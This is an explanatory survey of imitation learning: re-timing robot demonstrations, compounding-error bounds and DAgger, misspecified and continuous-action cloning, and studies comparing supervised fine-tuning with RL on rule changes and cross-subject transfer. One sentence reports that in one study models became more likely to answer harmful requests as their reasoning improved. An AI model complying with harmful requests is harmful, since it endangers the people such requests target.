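An imitator can also exceed its demonstrators if someone improves the recordings first. Li, Liu and Zhao (2026) did this for simulated robot arms in *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit*. People who operate such arms remotely tend to be slow, and in these recordings they used only a third to two thirds of the movement the arm's controller allows per time step. A cloned policy learns the same slow pace.

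One way to make the policy faster is to merge every two consecutive commands into one larger command and train on the result, but some merged commands require more movement than the controller can deliver in one step. The policy is then trained on positions that the arm does not reach. When the researchers doubled the speed of a can-moving task, 60% of the training examples exceeded the limit and the policy's success rate fell to 60%. At triple speed, 72% exceeded the limit and the success rate was 1%.

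Li and colleagues instead merge commands only if their sum stays within the controller's limit. The table compares policies trained on the original recordings, on recordings at double speed, and on recordings edited with this rule. In this comparison, the rule merged at most two commands at a time. Each entry gives the success rate and the average number of steps in successful attempts.

| Task | Original recordings | Double speed | Merged within the limit |
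|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a can | 92%, 110 steps | 60%, 83 steps | 96%, 92 steps |
| Fitting a square nut | 62%, 168 steps | 64%, 110 steps | 76%, 115 steps |
| Hanging a tool | 16%, 536 steps | about 0% | 24%, 339 steps |

On a fourth, easier task, lifting an object, simply doubling the speed also worked well because the movements stayed far below the limit. On the three tasks in the table, the edited recordings ran 1.25 to 1.51 times as fast as the originals, so the policies learned to work faster than their human demonstrators. However, the policy for hanging a tool still failed about three times in four.

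These results are compatible with the theorem that an exact imitator cannot beat its best demonstrator. The policy still imitates its training data, but that data is now faster than any demonstration the operators gave. The extra speed comes from the researchers' knowledge of the controller and from the operators having moved more slowly than it allowed. When the demonstrations came from a machine that already used 95% of the controller's limit, the rule could merge almost nothing, and the policy gained little speed.

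## Why an imitator can do worse than its demonstrators

A cloned policy's mistakes can lead to further mistakes, and in the worst case the damage grows with the square of the task's length. This worst case can be avoided if the model can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly and chooses among discrete actions, such as chess moves or tokens. If the model cannot represent that policy exactly, or if its actions are continuous, its errors can again grow with the task's length.

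### How one slip leads to others

Suppose a model steers a go-kart around a track that floats in space. Like the network in Pomerleau's van, it has learned from a driver who stays near the middle of the road. In one bend, the model turns slightly too late, and the kart ends up near the edge. The driver would quickly correct this mistake, but no training image shows the track from that angle, so the model's steering is little better than a guess. The guess may take the kart even further from the middle, where the model's predictions are worse still, until the kart falls off. Researchers call this compounding error.

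The number of mistakes a policy makes depends heavily on whether it can recover from a slip. Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of a slip at each step in familiar situations, and the task lasts 100 steps. If it always recovers immediately, it makes 0.1 mistakes per attempt on average. If it never recovers from its first slip, so that every later step is also a mistake, the average is 4.9. Both policies are 99.9% accurate in the demonstrator's situations, so testing them on held-out demonstrations could not distinguish them.

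### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved how bad this can get. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability, averaged over the situations the expert visits, that the learner's action differs from the expert's. If $C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ is the expert, then

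$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The chance that the learner ever leaves the expert's path during an attempt is at most $T\epsilon$. After leaving, it incurs a loss of at most 1 per step, or $T$ in total, so the expected extra loss is at most $T^2\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the chance of leaving the path is at most 0.1, and the bound on the extra loss is 10. If each mistake added a loss of at most 1 and had no after-effects, the bound would be $T\epsilon$, or 0.1. Doubling the length of the task doubles this linear bound to 0.2 but quadruples the quadratic one to 40.

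The theorem assumes almost nothing about the task or the learning method, so it must hold even in environments where one wrong action ruins everything that follows. Some tasks do behave this way. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a formula by Kääriäinen for the mistakes of a sequence predictor that trained on correct previous outputs. The formula applies, for example, to a model that should output the same bit every time and does so by copying its last output, with a 0.1% chance of a slip each time. After a slip, every output is wrong until another slip reverses it. Such a model makes 4.7 mistakes on average in a hundred outputs.

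### Asking the expert about the learner's situations

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. An ordinary clone first performs the task, and the expert then labels each situation it reached with the action they would have taken. A new policy trains on these examples together with the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. RL also trains a model on situations it reaches itself, but with a reward instead of the expert's labels.

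DAgger's guarantee depends on how easily the expert could recover from a mistake. Suppose that, if an expert took over after any single wrong action, the total penalty would be at most $u$ higher than if the action had been right. If the learner's error rate is $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, its total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most $uT\epsilon$. With $u = 1$ and the numbers above, that is 0.1. If one wrong turn can send the kart over a cliff with no way back, $u$ may be as large as $T$, which makes the bound quadratic in $T$ again. DAgger approaches this guarantee after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, provided that some policy available to the learner can match the expert's labels across all the collected situations.

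Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a floating track like the one described above. Extra laps by the human driver did not reduce the clone's falls, because the laps were all similar and contained few recoveries. After 15 rounds of training, with one lap of about 1,000 images per round, the DAgger policy never fell off. A policy trained with an earlier interactive method by Ross and Bagnell still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

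In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the clone never learned what to do when standing right against one and often got stuck there. More demonstrations did not help, but DAgger collected examples of these positions, and the model trained on them learned to get free. The benefit was smaller in handwriting recognition, where DAgger raised character accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. In that task, the model's earlier predictions affect only a small part of its input, the previous letter, so one mistake is less likely to cause others.

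The method needs an expert who can answer questions about the learner's mistakes. A robotics laboratory may have one, but nobody can ask the people who wrote millions of web pages how they would continue a language model's flawed paragraph.

### When longer tasks need not be harder

In theory, cloning needs such help less often than the quadratic bound suggests. Foster and colleagues prove a precise version of the earlier bound on imperfect copies, for a demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given situation. The learner minimises the log loss, the standard cloning loss, over a finite class of policies $\Pi$ that contains the demonstrator's. With $n$ complete demonstrations and a total reward between 0 and $R$, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

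$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ is the average total reward. The number of steps does not appear. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations, $R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the clone loses at most 0.014, whether the task lasts ten steps or ten thousand.

An example shows why length can drop out. Suppose a candidate policy disagrees with the demonstrator at some point in 10% of attempts. The chance that 100 demonstrations contain no disagreement is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000, however long each one is. Since the class also contains a policy that never disagrees, training will almost certainly reject this candidate. The data therefore limits the chance that the clone disagrees at any point in an attempt. This chance is the same on the clone's own attempts as on the demonstrator's, because the two face the same situations until they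 first disagree. The proof then assumes the worst case, in which a clone loses the entire reward $R$ after its first disagreement.

Ross and Bagnell's theorem is still correct. It assumes a fixed error rate per step, so a longer task gives the learner more chances to leave the demonstrator's path. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of demonstrations, so a longer task also gives the learner more evidence about the demonstrator, because each demonstration is longer.

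The conditions of the new theorem affect the result in different ways:

- **Total reward.** If every step can earn a point, $R$ grows with the length of the task, and so does the bound. Foster and colleagues prove that no method, even an interactive one, can avoid this linear growth in general.
- **Size of the class.** A policy with separate parameters for each step needs a class whose $\log|\Pi|$ grows with the number of steps. This adds another factor of the length, which can bring back quadratic growth, and DAgger can then help. Transformers use the same parameters at every step.
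- **A predictable demonstrator.** If the demonstrator acts partly at random, the error may shrink only with $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. For a fixed total reward, it still need not grow with length.
- **The log loss.** Simply counting wrong actions gives a similar guarantee if training finds a perfect match. But if training stops slightly short of the optimum, the length of the task can multiply the resulting error. With the log loss, it does not.

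In experiments with tasks of 50 to 500 steps, the gap between clone and demonstrator did not grow with task length for a simulated walking robot, and it shrank slightly in the Atari game BeamRider. Small language models that had to close brackets in the right order did worse on longer strings, which Foster and colleagues attribute to longer strings requiring a more complex policy. All the demonstrators were neural networks, and each clone had the same architecture as its demonstrator, so the clone was certain to be able to represent the demonstrator's policy, which is not guaranteed when the demonstrator is human.

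### When the model cannot represent the demonstrator

An imitator may be unable to represent its demonstrator's policy, as when a small language model imitates a much larger one, or a policy that receives only the current camera image imitates a driver who remembers the last minute. Theorists call this misspecification. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares the learned policy with the best one the imitator can represent, measuring each policy's error by the squared Hellinger distance between its distribution over complete outputs and the demonstrator's. Even with unlimited data, minimising the log loss can select a policy whose error is larger than the best policy's by a factor proportional to the number of steps $H$. The factor can be infinite if some of the policies the imitator can represent give zero probability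 to things the demonstrator does.

An imitator can do worse than its demonstrator even without compounding errors. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, described here for sequences of 100 bits. For 99% of prompts, the demonstrator's bits are fair coin flips, and for the other 1%, every bit is a 1. The model has one adjustable number, between 0 and 1, that controls how strongly it prefers 1s. This preference, measured in log-odds, is ten times as strong on the rare prompts.

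At 0, the model is perfect on the common prompts and fails on the rare ones. At 1, it gives each 1 a probability of 73% on the rare prompts, so it still almost never produces a hundred 1s in a row, and it now gives 1s a probability of 52.5% on the common prompts. The second setting is clearly worse, but its log loss is lower. Averaged over all prompts, the loss falls by 0.38 from the rare ones, where small gains add up over a hundred bits, and rises by only 0.12 from the common ones. The second setting's squared Hellinger error is about four times that of the first. In the version with 10,000 bits, where rare prompts are one in 10,000, it is about 300 times as large. The model's earlier outputs can't cause later errors here, because each bit's probability depends only on the prompt.

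A different training objective could in principle avoid the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues show that comparing pairs of policies on complete sequences keeps the factor constant, but this requires an impractical search over both policies at once. They also prove that any method that sums separate losses for each token can suffer a factor proportional to $H$. Their proof uses policies with separate parameters for each step and a mismatch exponentially small in $H$, so it is weak evidence about how large the effect is in typical models.

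In November 2026, Jiang and colleagues showed that, for a simple class of models with two tokens and fixed features, a polynomial-time algorithm can reduce the factor to order $\sqrt{H}$, or to the order of the number of parameters if that is smaller. Ignoring constants, this reduces the factor for 10,000 tokens from 10,000 to at most 100. The algorithm limits the influence of a few exceptional sequences, like the strings of 1s above, that would otherwise dominate training. Jiang and colleagues also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm that must return a model from the class can improve on $\sqrt{H}$ in general. It is not known whether an efficient algorithm could do better by returning a model from outside the class, and the theorem does not cover transformers, which learn their features during training.

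### Steering angles and other continuous actions

A clone can copy a discrete action, such as a chess move, exactly, but a continuous one, such as a steering angle, will always be slightly off. If any difference counts as a disagreement, the clone disagrees with the demonstrator from the first step, so the theorems above give no useful guarantee. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can estimate certain smooth functions from $n$ exact samples with an error of only about $1/n$ and still have no chance of matching their values exactly.

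Cloning can fail badly even in a system that absorbs disturbances. Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both with and without the expert's control. Their theorem covers clones that respond smoothly to the current state alone, with any randomness in their actions the same in every state. When these clones act, their error can exceed the error achievable on the demonstrations by a factor proportional to $1.05^H$, up to a ceiling, where $H$ is the number of steps. $1.05^H$ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

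The proof uses two machines, each with its own expert, and a learner with too little data to tell which machine the demonstrations came from. Each expert's corrections stabilise its own machine but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe on both machines, but it would not imitate either expert. A learner that imitates well therefore risks destabilising the machine it controls, so that its small errors grow at every step. The argument applies to every method that trains only on recorded data, including RL.

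Policies that use action chunking, which means committing to several actions at a time, can avoid this result. So can diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. In a simulation of a difficult case, a diffusion policy drifted less than an ordinary clone, and committing to four or eight actions at a time reduced the drift further. But applying no control at all eventually did better than every learned policy. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

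Better demonstrations can also help. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning works well if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path and the expert's corrections keep the system stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording, so the data includes the expert's recoveries. This has the same purpose as Pomerleau's shifted camera images, and it removes the theoretical need to consult the expert repeatedly.

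Exponential growth is a worst case. The simulated walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions, but its clone did not perform worse on longer tasks.

### Sixty times more data for a Klask robot

If compounding error is the main problem, more demonstrations of the same kind may improve a clone's predictions without improving its results. *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) reports this pattern in Klask, a table-top game in which two players move pegs with magnets under the board to knock a ball into each other's goal. The researchers recorded an RL-trained program playing against itself in simulation and trained clones on 80,000, 250,000, 1 million and 5 million steps of its play, with five training runs for each amount.

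At all four sizes, the clones' average goal difference was worse than the demonstrator's by about 1.5 goals per hundred episodes. But their predictions of the demonstrator's actions in held-out demonstrations improved from each size to the next, explaining 44%, 57%, 62% and 67% of the variation.

Sohm and colleagues also tested the clone trained on the most data on a physical robot. The clone and the demonstrator played the same human opponent in two sessions totalling 7.3 minutes. The clone engaged the ball 31% less often than the demonstrator and was slower to return to it after losing contact. This fits the explanation that the clone recovers poorly from unfamiliar situations.

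The study does not establish that explanation, however. The researchers did not try DAgger, which would have tested it more directly, and they did not separate the clone's own errors from the effects of its opponent's play. The gap is also small, and the confidence intervals overlap, so more data could still have a modest benefit. All the clones used the same small network of two 64-unit layers. Its predictions still did not account for a third of the variation after 5 million steps, so it may have been unable to represent the demonstrator. A larger network might have closed the gap. The demonstrator itself won only 10% of its games against a recreational human player.

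The result is therefore compatible with Foster and colleagues' theorem. Two of the theorem's main conditions may not hold here, because Klask involves continuous commands and the network may have been too small.

### What decides whether the limit holds

Language models have discrete actions and use the same parameters at every step, which favours reliability. It is doubtful that they meet the condition of being able to represent everyone who wrote their training text. In practice, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more errors when their context contains their own past errors. In tests on Gemma 3 12B, hiding all but the most recent turns improved performance, although this only works when the task doesn't depend on older information. Asking models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

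*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises related experiments in which Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters looked up numbers and kept a running total. Past errors caused further errors regardless of the model's size, but letting the models reason before answering removed the effect. Modern language models have usually had training other than cloning, so these experiments do not isolate cloning's contribution.

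Copying alone does not make an imitator less reliable than its demonstrator. If actions are discrete and the model can represent the demonstrator's behaviour, enough demonstrations make the gap between them as small as desired, even on long tasks. If either condition fails, a gap may remain even with more demonstrations of the same kind. Its size depends largely on whether mistakes are recoverable and whether the training data shows how to recover from them.

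## Whether imitation carries over when the rules change

A language model trained to imitate answers without reasoning, on prompts that never vary, often keeps applying the old rule after the rule changes, even if the prompt states the new one. Models trained with RL did much better in an early comparison, which led to the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". But varying the prompts and including the reasoning in the demonstrations removes most of this failure without changing the cloning loss. Models trained by imitation still do poorly on problems much harder than the demonstrated ones, though so did models trained with RL in the same experiments.

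### A card game and a walk through New York

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues. In their first task, a card game called GeneralPoints, the model receives four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each card's value exactly once and equals 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. At test time they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of these face cards. The prompt always states the rule that applies.

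The second task, V-IRL, uses street views of real cities. The model follows written directions, such as "turn left to face east", one action at a time. In training, it turns by naming one of eight compass directions. At test time, it must choose from "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right", which the prompt lists.

Both tasks have a text version and an image version. With images, the researchers could also change the visual input while keeping the rules the same. They trained on black suits and tested on red ones, and trained on routes in New York and tested on 18 routes in nine cities around the world.

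Chu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model that accepts text and images. They first fine-tuned it on expert answers, then trained two copies of the fine-tuned model further, one with more SFT and the other with RL. For RL they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy.

The researchers compared SFT and RL at equal computation. They estimate that a model with $N$ parameters takes $6N$ operations to train on one token and $2N$ to generate one. In the card game, they estimate that RL processes about six tokens while generating attempts for each token it trains on. Each training token therefore takes about $6N + 6 \times 2N = 18N$ operations, so RL trained on about a third as many tokens as SFT after their shared start.

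### One hand under two rules

Suppose the cards are 1, 3, king and 6. The model must first list their values and then give an equation. Under the training rule, a correct answer lists 1, 3, 10 and 6 and gives

$$(10 \times 3) - (6 \div 1) = 24$$

Under the new rule the king is worth 13, and a correct answer is

$$(6 \times (13 - 1)) \div 3 = 24$$

A model that has memorised the old rule still lists the king as 10 and gives the first equation. Its arithmetic is right, but no card is worth 10 any more. With the king's new value, the same equation would give 33.

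A model can also fail by following the new rule but getting the arithmetic wrong. In a sample answer that Chu and colleagues print for these cards, the model correctly reads the king as 13 but then claims that (1 + 6) × 3 + 13 equals 24, when it equals 34. Both kinds of failure score zero, so they look the same in the success rate.

A fine-tuned model also applies a memorised rule in the navigation task. In one example, the model has to turn right to face northwest, and the prompt allows only the four relative directions, but it answers "northwest".

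### Scores after the change

The table gives Chu and colleagues' results as percentages. The two rows on relative directions count individual correct actions, and the others count whole hands or routes.

| Change at test time | Shared start | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Relative directions, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
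| Relative directions, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Red suits instead of black | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Other cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

More SFT lowered the score in every row, and RL raised it. The most striking fall is in text navigation, where the model already chose the right relative direction most of the time before the extra SFT. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) distinguishes losing an existing ability from failing to acquire a new one, and points out that many comparisons of SFT with RL measure the loss of existing abilities. The fall in text navigation is clearly such a loss. Its size may partly reflect the set-up. An attempt at a route ends after two wrong answers at the same step, so a model that keeps giving compass directions will fail at the first turn.

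Some of the other differences are less impressive than they look. The last row covers only 18 routes, so SFT's fall from 16.7% to 11.1% means it completed two routes instead of three, although RL's rise to 14 routes is large. In the image version with relative directions, neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes. RL's gain of 3.5 points in the text card game is also small. If the test had about as many hands as a later replication, which used 234, that gain is roughly the size of the statistical error, while SFT's fall of 8.1 points is well beyond it.

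On the training rules, both methods improved in most cases. The exception was the card game with images, where SFT did not get past about 30% in ten further runs with different settings. The replication, *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025), includes a table in which RL's gains under the changed rules match those of Chu and colleagues. In the same table, RL's gains on the training rule are 15.3 points for the text card game and 15.0 for text navigation. Less than a quarter of RL's gain in the card game therefore carried over to the new rule, compared with about three quarters in navigation.

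The comparison also depends on when SFT stops. Jin and colleagues tested checkpoints throughout training and found that accuracy on the new card values rises early in SFT and then falls. In one run, it fell from 16% to 5% between checkpoints 100 and 1200, even as accuracy on the training rule rose from 25% to 76%. They also started RL from 16 SFT checkpoints of another model, Qwen-2.5-7B. The best resulting score on the new values was 19.7%, which SFT alone had already reached at checkpoint 100.

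### Prompts that never vary

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the memorised rule to training data in which the cards change from one example to the next but the sentence that gives the face cards' values never does. A model can reach a low loss without using that sentence, so it learns to ignore it.

They tested this with the language models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GeneralPoints and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban demonstrations were 3,981 single moves from puzzles with one box on a 6 × 6 grid, and they always used the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". At test time, the prompt renamed the commands, for example to the numbers 1 to 4.

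After ordinary SFT, Qwen solved 98% of puzzles with the original commands and Llama solved 92%. Neither model solved any when the commands were renamed, with any of three sets of new names.

The researchers then built "fake environments", in which the prompt gives the new rule but the scoring still follows the old one, so a model that ignores the new rule will do well. Qwen scored 93% in the fake version of Sokoban and Llama scored 90%, close to their results on the original task. The models had therefore kept their skill at the puzzle but were still answering in the old vocabulary. Llama did the same in the card game, scoring 68% in the fake version and 71% on the real training rule.

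To address this, the researchers varied the part of the prompt that had been constant. Each Sokoban example now used four random words as commands, defined in the prompt. Success with unseen command names rose from zero to between 84% and 92%, and scores in the fake environment fell to zero. For the card game, the researchers trained the models on several sets of face-card values, such as 8 for all three cards, or 7, 8 and 9. When the face cards were all worth 5 at test time, Qwen's success rose from 23% to 71% and Llama's from 0% to 64%.

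Contradictory prompts don't explain the failure of ordinary SFT either. In the sample prompts that Chu and colleagues print for the new card values, the description of the answer format still gives the face cards as 10. If the real prompts contained the same contradiction, it may have lowered the scores. But ordinary SFT also failed in Lin and colleagues' experiments, where the rules and the format description give the same values.

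### New numbers and worked reasoning

Varied prompts barely improved success on the rule that Chu and colleagues had tested, in which face cards are worth 11, 12 and 13. Qwen's success rate rose from 6% to 7% and Llama's from 0% to 6%. This test changes two things at once, since the model has to read a new rule and calculate with numbers above 10, which never appear in training.

A model could learn the original game by memorising many of the solutions, without learning much arithmetic. If no card is worth more than 10, there are only 715 possible combinations of four values, ignoring order, and Chu and colleagues' full dataset has 800,000 demonstrations. The memorised solutions would be useless for a hand containing a 13.

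Lin and colleagues therefore changed the demonstrations as well, so that each included the reasoning that led to the answer (a chain of thought) instead of the answer alone. The table shows percentage success rates in the card game, with Qwen first and Llama second. The last two columns cover harder versions of the game, one with at least one number from 14 to 19 and one with five cards.

| Training | Face cards 10 (training rule) | All 5 | 11, 12, 13 | Numbers 14–19 | Five cards |
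|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 61 / 71 | 23 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 1 |
| Answers, varied prompts | 78 / 82 | 71 / 64 | 7 / 6 | 3 / 4 | 1 / 0 |
| Worked reasoning | 95 / 96 | 90 / 91 | 86 / 86 | 80 / 80 | 26 / 18 |
| Reasoning, varied prompts | 96 / 97 | 93 / 93 | 89 / 89 | 84 / 82 | 29 / 23 |
| RL | 93 / 92 | 80 / 87 | 80 / 76 | 69 / 65 | 22 / 37 |

In this game, worked reasoning alone fixed most of the problem, even though the rule in the training prompts never varied. A likely reason is that the model can try several equations before committing to one, which works as well with a 13 as with a 10. Writing out the reasoning may also lead it to restate the cards' values from the prompt.

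In Sokoban, models that had learned from worked reasoning handled renamed commands reliably only when their training prompts also varied. They succeeded at least 95% of the time with varied prompts, compared with between 21% and 80% with fixed prompts, depending on the model and the names.

Neither change made the models good at much harder problems. The best imitators solved 29% of the five-card hands. On a 10 × 10 Sokoban grid with two boxes, Qwen solved 40% of puzzles and Llama 30% with reasoning and varied prompts, compared with 19% and 8% with answers alone. RL was not clearly better. It beat the imitators on five cards with Llama but not with Qwen, and it solved only 10% and 2% of the hardest Sokoban puzzles.

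The transfer limit therefore looks much weaker when the rules change than when the difficulty changes. However, varying the prompts requires someone to know in advance what kind of thing might change. The random words in the Sokoban prompts taught the models to look up the commands, but that training would not prepare them for a version where the player can pull boxes.

### Equal computation, unequal information

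Chu and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computation but different information. SFT trained the model on one correct expert answer per prompt. RL scored the model's own answers: 5 points for a correct equation, −1 for a valid equation with the wrong result, −2 for using a number not on the cards and −3 for most other errors. RL also gave the model up to five attempts at each hand, with a message from the checker after each failure.

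The test also allowed several attempts and counted a hand as solved if any of them was right. RL training had used this format, while SFT had used only first attempts. This difference seems to matter, since accuracy on the new card values rose by only 0.48 points when RL training allowed one attempt per hand. With three, five and ten attempts, and the same total computation, it rose by 2.15, 2.99 and 5.99 points.

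Chu and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They fine-tuned another model on sequences that included wrong attempts and the checker's messages, and it also got worse on the new rule. They concluded that SFT itself causes memorisation, rather than the data. Lin and colleagues used the same loss and changed only the data, and their results contradict that conclusion. The wrong attempts added one kind of variety, which did not help, but the rule in the prompt stayed as constant as before.

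Still, RL did have an advantage in the original experiment. The RL-trained model also saw only one rule during training and was never rewarded for following a different one, yet it kept the ability to do so. RL needed a reasonable starting point, however. Without any SFT, the model's output was rambling and RL made no progress. When RL started from a checkpoint that had already overfit to the old rule, it could not restore performance on the new one.

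Lin and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, favours imitation. Their worked reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which they had first trained with RL on the same task. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and kept the correct ones, so the imitators benefited from what RL had already found. In Sokoban, RL rewarded the model only for matching the expert's move, not for other good moves, and Llama solved only 43% of the original puzzles after this training. The researchers also picked each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the test conditions, which makes all the results somewhat optimistic.

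These experiments show that an imitator can learn a skill that transfers to new rules if its demonstrations display that skill, though they do not show that such demonstrations would have been available without RL. The amount of data also matters. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that SFT generalised as well as RL when both had the same number of rollouts.

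### Finding the way in unfamiliar buildings

A robot-navigation experiment shows a similar gap without language models. In *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, Song (2025) trained networks from scratch in Habitat, a simulator of real indoor spaces. The agent receives the view in front of it and the distance and direction to its goal. At each step it can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop.

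Song compared behaviour cloning with PPO in four training scenes, with 2,000 pairs of starting points and goals in each. The cloned policy learned from the shortest path for every pair. PPO learned from its own attempts, with a reward at each step for getting closer to the goal and a bonus for reaching it. Both policies used the same network design.

The behaviour-cloned policy succeeded about 96% of the time on pairs from the training set. Its success rate dropped on new pairs in the same scenes, while PPO's was 96.75%. PPO also did better in 14 scenes that were not used to train either policy.

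Song then doubled the number of demonstrations. This nearly closed the gap between the clone and PPO on a score that accounts for path length, where a successful 10-metre route scores 0.8 if the shortest route is 8 metres. A gap in success rate remained. When the clone reached a goal, it took the shortest path, but PPO reached some goals that the clone could not, often by a longer route.

Song attributes the result to PPO's ability to combine pieces of different past attempts, including failed ones, into new routes, while the clone can only produce routes that resemble its demonstrations. The experiment does not isolate this mechanism, because a clone that has seen only shortest paths has never seen how to get back to one, and the compounding errors discussed earlier could produce the same result. Training the clone with DAgger, using the path planner as the expert, would help separate the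 two explanations. Song also sampled actions from both policies instead of taking the most probable one, which can disadvantage a clone whose errors are scattered.

The two methods again had unequal information. PPO's reward used the true map to measure the remaining distance from wherever the agent was, and PPO failed completely without this part of the reward. The clone had guidance only along the shortest paths. Song therefore recommends training clones on imperfect routes as well.

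According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), language models that learn only from the shortest correct solutions do not learn to backtrack, while those trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers do.

*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* withholds information from demonstrators so that they have to search, which can supply the search behaviour missing from other demonstrations. This improved results on unseen tasks, both for a real robot inserting pegs and in video games. In the paper's theory, the error on new tasks grows with $\sqrt{I/m}$, where $I$ measures how much the demonstrator knows about the particular task and $m$ is the number of tasks demonstrated. Halving what the demonstrator knows therefore reduces this term as much as doubling the number of tasks demonstrated.

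## How training data affects transfer to other subjects

A language model that learns to imitate only mathematical solutions can also get better at science and coding. This is most likely if the demonstrations show sound reasoning, the model trains on them for long enough, and it was already fairly capable. It also helps to have many varied demonstrations, including some from a model similar to the one in training. Early evidence that only RL transfers came from experiments that lacked some of these conditions. However, the best demonstrations came from models that RL had already improved, and in one study models became more likely to answer harmful requests as their reasoning improved.

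### An early advantage for RL

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 maths problems. For SFT, they sampled solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and kept those with correct final answers. For RL, they rewarded the model's own attempts when the final answer was correct.

RL raised the average score from 27.7% to 53.8% on four maths tests, from 30.2% to 51.0% on four tests of other reasoning, and from 45.7% to 53.2% on four tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a conversation. SFT raised the maths average to 49.8% and the other reasoning average to 45.3%, but lowered the average on tests that need little reasoning to 21.1%.

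SFT's gain in other reasoning came almost entirely from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 68.6%. On the remaining tests, which covered science, coding and healthcare, SFT raised the average only from 36.6% to 37.5%, while RL raised it to 46.2%.

The fall on tests that need little reasoning may partly be an artefact of scoring. One of these tests, HaluEval, requires a yes-or-no answer on whether a text contains invented information. Guessing would score about 50%, but the SFT model scored 2.3%, so the scoring program probably could not read most of its answers. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, the same base model scored 76.0% on a sample of this test after one pass of training on similar maths solutions. Ignoring a required format is a fault, but it does not show that the model lost knowledge.

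Some of the damage was clearly real, as scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. When asked for a resignation email, the SFT model used words typical of mathematical reasoning, such as "Hmm" and "Wait". RL changed the model's word choices much less, which may have helped preserve its other abilities.

Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 publicly available models, using a transferability index:

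$$\mathrm{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on other tests}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}}$$

A model that improves by 20% in mathematics and 10% elsewhere scores 50 on the index. The RL-trained models consistently scored higher than the SFT models, which often scored below zero on tests that need little reasoning. But the models also differed in size, data and starting point, and the index can be misleading when the gain in mathematics is small. For example, a second SFT model in the controlled experiment, trained on solutions without a long thinking stage, scored about 742 for other reasoning, compared with 80 for the RL model. Its mathematics average rose by less than five points, while its planning score rose more than sixfold from a very low start.

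### Demonstrations from a larger model or an RL-trained copy

Hou and colleagues asked whether SFT would transfer better with different demonstrations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on DAPO, a collection of 17,391 maths problems. During RL, the model made eight attempts at each problem. SFT initially used one correct solution per problem, from either the larger Qwen3-14B or the RL-trained copy of Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers allowed each of these two models up to 128 attempts per problem and found correct solutions to about 15,000 problems.

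They tested the resulting models on five maths tests and on twelve general reasoning tests in subjects such as science, planning and common sense. The last column of the table leaves out two of the twelve, MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning | Without the two MMLU-Pro tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.7 | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 50.9 | 43.8 | 44.7 |
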